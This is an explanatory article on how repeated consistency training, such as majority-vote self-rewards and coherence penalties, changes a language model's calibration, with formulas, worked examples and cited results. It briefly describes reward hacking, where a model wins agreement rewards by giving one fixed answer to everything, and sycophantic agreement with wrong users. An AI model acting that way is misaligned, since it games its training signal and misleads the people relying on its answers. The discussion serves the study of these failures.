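# How repeated consistency training affects a language model's calibration and generalisation

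## What consistency training is and what it can change in a model

Consistency training fine-tunes a language model to give consistent answers across repeated samples, different wordings of a question, or related questions, or to produce similar internal states for two versions of a prompt. It usually needs no correct answers because the model's own outputs supply the target. This makes it cheap, but it also means the model can be trained without any check on whether its answers are true.

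Consistency is agreement between a model's outputs (or internal states) across samples, wordings or related questions, whether or not those outputs are right. Suppose a developer asks a model one factual question in ten wordings, and the model gives the same wrong answer each time with 90% confidence. Its answers are perfectly consistent, so training that rewards matching answers would give it the maximum reward.

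Coherence is consistency across a whole set of answers, judged by rules such as logic or the laws of probability. Suppose a model always gives 70% to "the bridge opened before 1900" and 60% to the opposite claim. It is consistent on each question but incoherent across the two, because the probabilities should add up to 100%. Lowering the 60% to 30% would make the answers coherent, but the model could still be wrong about the bridge.

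One question cannot show whether the model's 90% confidence in its wrong answer was a fault. Calibration is the match between a model's stated or implied confidence and its actual rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the standard illustration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. A calibrated model therefore gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, and this could be one of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is independent of accuracy. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. The ten wordings of this question add almost nothing to a population of answers, because the model makes the same mistake on each.

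A developer who trains a model on ten wordings of a prompt also wants the effect to reach an eleventh, and perhaps a different subject. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the carry-over of a trained behaviour to inputs unlike those in the training set. These inputs can differ from the training set slightly or a great deal. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models (classifiers that screen text for harmful content) to be consistent across paraphrases, then tests them on writing styles absent from those paraphrases. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains a model to agree across prompt formats and tests it on both unseen formats and unseen datasets. A new format usually differs less from the training data than a new dataset does, so success on new formats is weak evidence about new datasets.

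Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designer wanted to measure. Consistency training risks this because it rewards agreement, which a model can achieve without considering the question. For example, a model can agree with itself perfectly by answering "Yes" to everything.

### Measuring confidence

Every standard calibration metric uses a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right. The task normally determines whether an answer is right, but researchers have to choose where the confidence score comes from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three sources: the probability that the model assigns to its own tokens, the confidence that it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can differ in how well calibrated they are. For example, a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities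 but badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse.

Agreement among a model's answers can serve as a confidence score. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) samples ten answers per question and uses the share that match the most frequent one, so six matches out of ten give 0.6. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it is awkward to use after consistency training. Successful training increases agreement by definition, so it raises the confidence score whether or not accuracy improves.

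Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary number. One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model gives ten answers, all at confidence 0.9, and six are right, they fall in a single bin with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.9, so the ECE is 0.3.

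The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the same ten answers, the score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33.

Both of these concern the size of the confidence numbers, whereas discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking.

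Three invented models show how far these numbers can diverge. All three answer the same ten questions and get the same six right.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 on every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 on the six right answers, 0.5 on the four wrong ones | 0.26 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

Model B has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can drive ECE to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every item. The Brier score ranks model C first because it responds to both properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution (roughly, how far the answers separate into more and less likely ones) and an uncertainty term, which depends only on the share of right answers.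 The uncertainty term is 0.24 for all three models, and model A's remaining 0.09 is the penalty for miscalibration. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all ten of C's answers into one wide bin lowers its ECE from 0.26 to 0.14 without changing any answer.

The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters for training because calibration is much easier to repair. A model's answer probabilities come from raw scores called logits. Guo and colleagues found that dividing all the logits by a single number $T$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities was often enough to calibrate a classifier. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the top answer stays the same. We can therefore call a model's overall level of confidence its confidence temperature. Rescaling does little for discrimination. With two possible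 answers, it doesn't change how items rank by confidence. With more, it can reorder some items, but there is no general reason to expect the new order to be better.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 600 multiple-choice questions before doing any training of their own. It got 57.3% right with an average confidence of 96.3%, and its ECE was 0.391. They fitted a temperature of about 10.5 on half the questions, which reduced the ECE on the other half to 0.074. Adjusting this single parameter therefore removed most of the miscalibration. The AUROC was 0.711, which means the model's confidence was decent but far from perfect at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

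### The general objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study of 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave, write consistency training as one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

Consistency training perturbs a prompt $x$, or how the model's response to it is sampled, in two ways, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. In each case, $f_\theta$ is the quantity measured from the model with weights $\theta$. Training minimises the average distance $d$ between the two measurements, without reference to a correct answer.

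Anyone who uses such a method has made four choices, whether or not they noticed making them.

Consistency training starts with choosing what to vary, which can be the random sample, the wording, the answer format, or whether the prompt includes a misleading hint. This choice determines which differences the model learns to ignore. If an intended paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, the model learns to ignore a difference that matters.

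Consistency training can require agreement in the final answer only, the full text of the response, the probabilities over all possible answers, or the model's internal activations.

The choice of disagreement measure directly affects a model's confidence. Suppose a model puts 90% on answer A under one wording and 60% on A under another. An exact-match test on the top answer shows no disagreement. The symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole probability distributions in both directions and averages the results, is about 0.27, and training to reduce it pulls the two confidence levels together. Whether they meet at 90%, at 60% or in between depends on the rest of the set-up.

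Finally, a developer can enforce consistency by adding the distance to the training loss or by rewarding agreement in reinforcement learning. The developer can also have the model generate several candidates, pick one by some rule, and fine-tune the model on it as a pseudo-label, meaning it is treated as the correct answer. One of the seven methods Africa and Mani tested has the model answer in plain form, with step-by-step reasoning, and as structured data, and keeps the example only if the plain answer matches at least one of the other two.

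A model can minimise the consistency objective by producing the same output for every prompt, which makes the distance zero everywhere. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this failure in a model that answers questions about medical images. When the researchers trained it only on a consistency loss over pairs of paraphrases, it learned to give one answer, such as "Yes", to all questions. They fixed this by adding a loss term for accuracy, which relies on the labelled answers that consistency training usually does without.

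### The families of method

Consistency training can use paired prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4", with a wrapped version in which the user first says that they like answer A. A sycophantic model, which agrees with the user even when the user is wrong, picks 5. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to give the wrapped prompt the same response it gave the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to reduce the squared distance between its internal activations on the two prompts, over the stretch of text that both prompts end with.

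Neither method teaches the model anything about arithmetic. Both rely on the clean response being good. Irpan and colleagues note that the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe, and in their experiments they kept only prompts on which the model already behaved safely. They also require the targets to come from the model being trained. Fine-tuning on responses from an older model is ordinary supervised training and risks passing on that model's weaknesses.

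A second family relies on agreement among samples. The model answers one question many times, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. With a majority-vote reward, each sampled response $y$ earns

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(y) = \text{majority answer}\big]$$

which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this on mathematics problems with 32 samples per problem. The bet behind it is that answers which recur across independent attempts are more often right. The vote can also run across wordings: the *Flip-Flop Consistency* method takes the majority over several versions of a prompt and then pulls the probabilities on the other versions towards the confident members of that majority. Co-Reward, one of many variants that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR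 Scale LLM Training?*, catalogue, combines a vote on the original question with a vote on a rephrased one.

Other methods use agreement between related tasks. DuPO, also in the catalogue of He and colleagues, pairs a task with its reverse. The model must recover the original input from its own output, for example by translating a sentence and then translating it back, and it is rewarded for the quality of the recovery. Because the original sentence exists independently of the model, a shared mistake is less likely to go unnoticed than in a vote. He and colleagues therefore class DuPO with rewards external to the model.

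The remaining family works on the coherence of probabilities. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, let a model answer the same multiple-choice question again and again while it can see its earlier answers. It learns nothing new about the question along the way, so its beliefs should show no systematic trend. Formally, if $\theta_n$ is the model's probability distribution over the options after $n$ answers, then

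$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_{n+k} \mid \text{the first } n \text{ answers}\big] = \theta_n$$

for every $k$, a condition that mathematicians call the martingale property. Llama-3.1-8B violated it on a commonsense question: its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers turned the condition into a training loss that removes the early drift. They are explicit that the criterion concerns the model's internal coherence and leaves external truth aside.

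### How it differs from plain self-training

Self-training is the broader practice of fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, with or without a test of agreement. The plain version has no test: sample an answer, train on it, carry on. One might expect this to make a model ever surer of itself, and in practice it often does, but the reason is less obvious than it looks. Sumit and colleagues show that if the samples come exactly from the model's own distribution $p_\theta$, the expected training update is zero:

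$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Plain self-training, in which a model trains on its own sampled answers, has no built-in tendency to shift the model's answer probabilities in a particular direction. It reinforces each answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, and these updates cancel on average. Individual updates still add noise, and the probabilities can drift steadily if the sampling doesn't exactly match the model's distribution or if the model trains on the same answer more than once. In one training loop that did both, the model's confidence rose.

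If each term is multiplied by a majority-vote reward, which tests whether an answer agrees with the most common one, and the majority answer is held fixed, the same algebra gives the gradient of the total probability on the majority answer. This gradient is generally not zero. The expected update therefore shifts probability towards the answer the model already gave most often, which is called sharpening. Sharpening helps on questions where the majority answer is right and does harm where it is wrong, and the reward is identical in both cases.

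### What "repeated" can mean

Repeating consistency training can mean taking more steps towards fixed targets. Irpan and colleagues use fixed targets in their version of BCT. The initial model writes all the target responses before training starts, and training makes one pass over them. Any further passes would use the same responses.

Repetition can also mean starting new rounds. A round is one cycle of generating targets with the current model and training on them, so in each new round the updated model writes the targets. Rounds vary widely in length. Sumit and colleagues ran five, each with 3,000 questions and two passes over the answers, so they repeated training in both senses. Shafayat and colleagues recomputed the majority answers for every batch of 16 problems, so each reinforcement-learning step was a round.

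Training for more steps on fixed targets can harm calibration. Guo and colleagues observed that once a classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, further training lowers the loss only by making it more confident. But the targets don't change during training, so one wrong pseudo-label doesn't lead to more, and the model can't make the targets easier to match by changing its own behaviour.

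With new rounds it can, and that is the feedback. He and colleagues work out what a single round of majority-vote training aims for when it includes the usual penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model at the start of the round. If that model gives the majority answer with probability $p$, the best it can do in the round is to raise this to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

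In other words, the odds on the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Set $\beta = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple, and take a question on which the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Training to the optimum moves the wrong answer to 80%. Further steps against the same label and the same starting model lead no further. But let the updated model sample again, vote again and serve as the new starting point, and the odds grow by the same factor once more: 92% after the second round, 97% after the third. Out of 32 samples, the right answer would turn up about 13 times before training and about once after three rounds, so the vote has less and less chance of correcting itself. (Real training usually takes one small update per round and covers only part of this distance each time.)

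The feedback also allows the unwanted solution to the general objective, in which the model gives one fixed answer to every problem. When the labels come from the current model, that answer wins every vote and earns the maximum reward on every problem, whereas stored labels reward it only where it happens to match. Shafayat and colleagues found that training stayed stable at comparable performance with labels stored in advance from the base model, but eventually collapsed with labels from the evolving model.

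"1,000 steps of consistency training" can describe very different procedures, depending on where the targets came from. To judge such a run, readers need to know the number of rounds, the number of passes within each round, and which checkpoint produced the targets. If the training penalises drift from a reference model, they also need to know whether that reference stayed fixed.

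## Choosing what the model must agree with

Two training runs can take their targets from the same checkpoint and still have opposite effects on a model's confidence. Suppose a model puts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on answer A under three wordings of a yes/no question. A developer could train it to put the average, 0.6, on A under every wording, which leaves it unsure. Or the developer could take a majority vote, which A wins two to one, and train the model to answer A every time, which makes it certain. Both methods make the model agree perfectly across wordings, but there is a mathematical reason to expect better probabilities only from averaging.

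### The nearest coherent probabilities

The argument starts from proper scoring rules, which score probabilities against outcomes so that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it holds. One example is the Brier score, which measures squared error. Someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because the same person expects an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 from reporting 1.

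The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that, under squared error, for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whatever the outcome, while no such alternative exists for a coherent set. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved the same result for every continuous proper scoring rule.

Take a model that gives 0.7 to a claim A and 0.5 to its negation. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4.

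| Probabilities of A and not-A | Total squared error if A is true | Total squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (incoherent) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (nearest coherent pair) | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (another coherent pair) | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 helps whether A is true or false. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 also makes the model coherent, but it helps only if A is true.

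Geometry explains why the nearest pair is safe. Plot the two probabilities as a point. The coherent pairs form a straight line through both possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dropping a perpendicular from the model's point to that line brings it closer to every point on the line, including whichever outcome turns out to be real. By Pythagoras, the squared error falls by the square of the distance moved, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With more questions, the line becomes a many-sided region whose corners are the possible outcomes. If $q$ is the model's set of probabilities, $\pi(q)$ the nearest coherent set (the projection of $q$) and $w$ any possible outcome, then

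$$\|\pi(q)-w\|^2 \le \|q-w\|^2 - \|q-\pi(q)\|^2$$

The same reasoning applies to different wordings of one question. A coherent model gives answer A the same probability under every wording. If a model gives it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 under three wordings, the nearest coherent choice is the average, 0.6, for all three. This lowers the total squared error from 0.66 to 0.48 if A is right, and from 1.26 to 1.08 if A is wrong. Certainty in A under all three wordings would also be coherent, but its error would be 0 if A is right and 3 if A is wrong.

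Checking full coherence over a large set of claims is computationally intractable in general. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that the inequality still holds when a developer enforces only some of the rules, because the permitted region remains convex and still contains every possible outcome. A developer can therefore correct for negation and paraphrase alone and keep the guarantee.

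But the guarantee covers only the total error over the questions corrected together, so the error on a single question can rise. In the example, if A is true, the squared error on A rises from 0.09 to 0.16, and the total falls only because the error on the negation falls by more. The guarantee also applies only to the exact correction, which replaces the model's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Fine-tuning may not produce this correction on the training questions. It also changes weights that the model uses for every question, and the theorem doesn't cover the effect on questions outside the training set.

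The theorem also doesn't guarantee a low ECE, which compares each stated probability with how often the claims are true. The correction doesn't change an overconfident model that is already coherent, and it can even raise ECE. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to A and 0.5 to not-A in half of its question pairs, and A is true in half of those. In the other pairs it assigns a coherent 0.7 and 0.3, and the claim at 0.7 is true 90% of the time. The two errors at 0.7 cancel, so the model's 0.7 forecasts come true 70% of the time overall, and its ECE is 0.05. Moving the incoherent pairs to 0.6 and 0.4 removes this cancellation and raises ECE to 0.15, even though the squared error falls on every pair that moved.

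### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent Bayesian forecaster expects to be well calibrated. If it gives a 30% probability to each of a long series of events, it expects about 30% of them to happen. The reasoning is almost circular, because the forecaster calculates that expectation from the same probabilities.

The theorem concerns only what a coherent forecaster expects. Oakes (1985), replying to Dawid, put this as "with probability one according to the forecaster's initial prior", meaning its beliefs before it saw any outcomes. That prior can be wrong. A forecaster convinced that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten is coherent and expects 90% of its calls of "heads" to succeed, but only half of them do. Dawid wrote of the theorem's "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". A coherent forecaster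 gives zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, so it cannot treat a bad track record as evidence that it is miscalibrated.

Whether a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) found that the forecaster always expects calibration if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, a forecaster facing exchangeable events (ones whose order makes no difference to its probabilities) expects calibration only if it treats them as independent. Language models usually answer a test set without feedback. Suppose 100 of the questions depend on the same election, so that either all of them come true or none do. A coherent model that gives each one 50% should expect a very high ECE on those questions.

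For consistency training, the upshot is that a model's self-consistency can't reveal its miscalibration. That takes outcomes or correct answers.

### The majority answer as a target

Model B in the earlier table of three invented models gives 0.6 to every answer and is right on 60% of them, so its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.24. If training towards its majority answers raises its confidence to 1.0 while its accuracy stays at 60%, its ECE and Brier score both rise to 0.4, even though the new probabilities, 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for everything else, are perfectly coherent.

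Accuracy might rise as well, so it is worth asking how much it would have to. At confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the expected Brier score is

$$a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

At full confidence this simplifies to $1-a$. Accuracy would have to rise 16 points, to 76%, just to restore the original score of 0.24, and ECE would still be 0.24. Majority voting does sometimes raise accuracy, but 16 points is a lot to expect.

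The majority-vote reward encourages overconfidence because raising the probability of the majority answer increases the reward at a constant rate, all the way up to 1. Absolute error has the same flaw. Under a proper scoring rule, by contrast, a model that is right 60% of the time gets its best expected score by reporting 60% confidence.

### How far consistency tracks accuracy

Consistency checks suit forecasting because the right answers don't exist yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, then compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. A positive correlation means that less consistent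 forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from prediction platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get equal probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Agreement across paraphrases, which much consistency training rewards, was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions. This may be because a forecaster can pass the easier checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives 50% to everything passes the paraphrase and negation checks. That forecaster fails the conditional check, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

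The link between coherence and accuracy looks stronger in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). A Dutch book is a set of bets that profits at the forecaster's expense whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 logically related events about the next day's return on a stock. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But the models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit from betting against them varied about a hundredfold, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

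Neither study can show that making a given model more coherent would make it more accurate, because both compare different models. More capable models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) fits this explanation, reporting that larger and more capable models update their probabilities more coherently. Paleka and colleagues accept that capability explains part of the correlation they found. Their forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the correlations for the combined checks.

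Training a model to forecast accurately can also make its forecasts more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting. After training, the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in the model's forecasts fell by 15% overall, although the probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation became less consistent.

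Paleka and colleagues also ran a more direct test, without training any weights. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates logically related ones, and gets a probability for each from a base model. It then computes the coherent set of probabilities that a trader would use to bet against the model's answers, and returns the corrected probability for the original question. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, this improved consistency on the checks they corrected for, but did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or the Brier score.

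This result is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only the total for each corrected set, whereas the procedure keeps one number from each set and discards the rest. The output may also be inconsistent. If a chain of paraphrases gets 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the procedure averages each with the next, the first two become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ. Paleka and colleagues tried only a few configurations because of the cost, so the result is preliminary. It is still the best available reason not to assume from the correlations that making a model more consistent will improve it.

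Agreement between samples is an even poorer guide to coherence. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model they used for most of their experiments, gave identical answers across five repeated runs 95% of the time. Averaging the runs barely reduced its incoherence. A majority-vote reward would have corrected almost nothing, since the model's answers to related questions contradicted each other in the same way on nearly every run. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence without any training.

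### Choosing a consistent set of true claims

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) uses logic to choose training targets. A model writes seed claims, then writes claims that each seed implies or contradicts, and rates how likely each claim is to be true. The procedure multiplies these ratings to score every combination of true and false labels, discards the combinations that break a logical relation, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model then trains on the result.

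They tested this with Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. Training without labelled data raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached 77.5%, so that step seems to add to the gains from ordinary self-training. On pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, the share of pairs in which the model marked both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 73.0%. A variant that generated only contradictions cut the "both true" share further, to 12.0%, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.0%.

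Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their method improves the model's answer to a question if two conditions hold. The seed answers that lead to the question must be right often enough, and being given a correct related answer must make the model sufficiently more likely to answer correctly. Both conditions depend on whether the model's outputs are true, so checking consistency alone cannot verify them.

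The method also handles uncertainty poorly, because it can mark a claim as true for training when the model's own ratings imply that the claim is probably false. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a seed claim and 0.55 to a claim that contradicts it. They can't both be true, which leaves three combinations. "Seed true, other false" scores 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, "seed false, other true" scores 0.22, and "both false" scores 0.18. The procedure keeps the first and trains on the seed as a fact. But if we rescale the three scores to add up to 1, the probability that the seed is true is only 0.40.

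Akyürek and colleagues suggest, but do not pursue, a probabilistic version that would replace hard labels with such rescaled probabilities. It would preserve uncertainty, but its targets would differ from the nearest coherent pair, 0.525 and 0.475, which is the only pair the guarantee applies to.

### Fine-tuning on the probabilities themselves

Kim and colleagues train on whole distributions. Their martingale condition requires that a model's beliefs not drift while it answers one question repeatedly. Their loss compares the model's average prediction at an early answer with its average prediction a few answers later, and treats the later one as a fixed target. If the later distribution is 60/40, the model is trained to move the early one towards 60/40.

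The training greatly reduced the drift. Its effect on calibration was mixed, as these ECE values for Llama-3.1-8B show. "Seed answers" are answers sampled from the model in the ordinary way and then placed in the prompt.

| Model and prompt | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, asked directly | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Original, five seed answers | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
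| Trained, one seed answer | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Trained, five seed answers | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

With five seed answers, the trained model was better calibrated than the original model answering directly on all three benchmarks, and accuracy stayed within about a point. With one seed answer, its calibration was worse on two of the three. On TinyMMLU, five seed answers helped the original model more than the trained one. These results support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that reducing martingale violations doesn't by itself ensure calibration.

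Dragonevskiy penalised incoherence directly, in small experiments that no other group has yet repeated. The penalty was the profit a bettor could make from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's inconsistent probabilities, either for a claim and its negation or for the same claim in two question formats. The model also trained on labelled facts. The typical negation violation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs ended with chance-level accuracy on simple chains of reasoning. Inspection showed two kinds of collapse, both of which are coherent. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5, and in the other it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but were no longer related to the truth.

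A follow-up added a Brier penalty on claims of known truth, weakened the coherence penalty and kept the best checkpoint from each run. Eight of ten runs then passed the stability test, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for training on the task alone. Agreement between formats did not improve in runs with the Brier term but no coherence penalty, so the coherence penalty was needed for that improvement. The recipe was less reliable at 7 billion parameters, where one run in four fell to roughly chance accuracy on facts. Dragonevskiy also found that the original 7B model had near-zero incoherence but was almost totally confident on most items, which shows that a low incoherence score can be a symptom of overconfidence.

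These results suggest that a coherence penalty needs other training terms beside it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using de Finetti's theorem as a test and training penalty that need no labels. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) combines such a penalty with two others of roughly equal weight: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, and the squared distance from the original forecasts. The distance term keeps training close to the theorem's safe correction. For the pair at 0.7 and 0.5, equal weights on squared distance and squared violation would move the probabilities to about 0.63 and 0.43, two thirds of the way to the nearest coherent pair. Moving only part of the way there still lowers the total squared error, whichever outcome occurs.

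When outcomes are plentiful, developers can train the model directly on a proper scoring rule instead of on consistency. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every variant trained this way had a lower Brier score and ECE than the base model.

### Which targets keep uncertainty

A developer choosing a target can ask what it does to a question on which the model is right to be 60% sure.

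| Target | Effect on a justified 0.6 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent probabilities | Usually a small shift | Fine-tuning may miss the exact correction |
| Average distribution over wordings or repeated answers | Stays near 0.6 if the average does | The average may itself be miscalibrated |
| Coherence penalty with no anchor | Anything from 0.5 to 1.0 | Collapse to uninformative or extreme probabilities |
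| Most probable consistent set of true/false labels | Becomes "true" or "false" | Weak beliefs become training facts |
| Majority answer | Moves towards 1.0 | Confidence outruns accuracy |

Written responses fall in between. BCT uses them as targets, training the model to reproduce its own response to a clean prompt. If the developer samples those responses in proportion to the model's probabilities, the targets preserve a 60/40 split on average across many similar prompts. If the developer always takes the most likely response, the split is lost, as it is with a majority vote.

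Hard targets are reasonable when users need only a single answer and nobody acts on the confidence. They are a poor choice if a later system will use the confidence to decide which answers a person should check. Refitting the temperature after training corrects general overconfidence, but if training has pushed two questions from 0.6 and 0.9 confidence to nearly the same level, it can't separate them again. When confidence will be used this way, it is safer to store the full probabilities as targets, penalise distance from the original forecasts, and keep some questions with known answers in the loss.

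## Repeating the training: why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Training a model on its own majority answers harms calibration because it pushes a justified 60% confidence towards certainty. Majority voting is still the most common choice when a model has to supply its own rewards, according to Ding (2026) in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Accuracy usually rises for a while, which makes the worse calibration look acceptable. If training continues, accuracy tends to fall again, sometimes to almost nothing, while the reward climbs to its maximum.

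### One round, step by step

In each round, the model samples several responses to a problem and trains towards the majority answer. A full round multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the model as it was at the start of the round.

He and colleagues derive this factor from the known solution to the penalised objective. If the starting model gives response $y$ the probability $\pi(y)$ and the reward is $r(y)$, the best new probability is

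$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the reward is 1 or 0, the formula multiplies every majority response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and every other response by 1. Dividing by $Z$ affects all of them equally, so the odds change by exactly that factor.

The "majority" answer is the most common one, even if it gets less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a problem, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, four full rounds raise the leading answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and then 0.97. The runner-up, which began only 0.05 behind, ends below 0.02. These numbers are the same whichever of the three answers is right.

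In the theory, the penalty is measured from a new starting point each round. In practice, it is usually measured from a fixed copy of the original model, which in principle limits the damage. As long as the same answer keeps winning, its odds can never exceed $e^{1/\beta}$ times their original value, however many rounds there are. But this limit only matters if the penalty is strong: keeping the answer that started at probability 0.40 from rising above 0.83 requires $\beta = 0.5$. He et al. used no penalty by default. When they tried $\beta = 0.005$, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

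### What the convergence theorem needs

He and colleagues prove that repeated rounds drive the probability of the majority answer to 1. The responses that give this answer keep their original proportions relative to one another. In theory, then, a fully converged model can still reason in many different ways, though it always reaches the same answer.

The main text of their paper assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its probability rises at every step. A rising probability isn't enough, because it can level off, as in the sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, which never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

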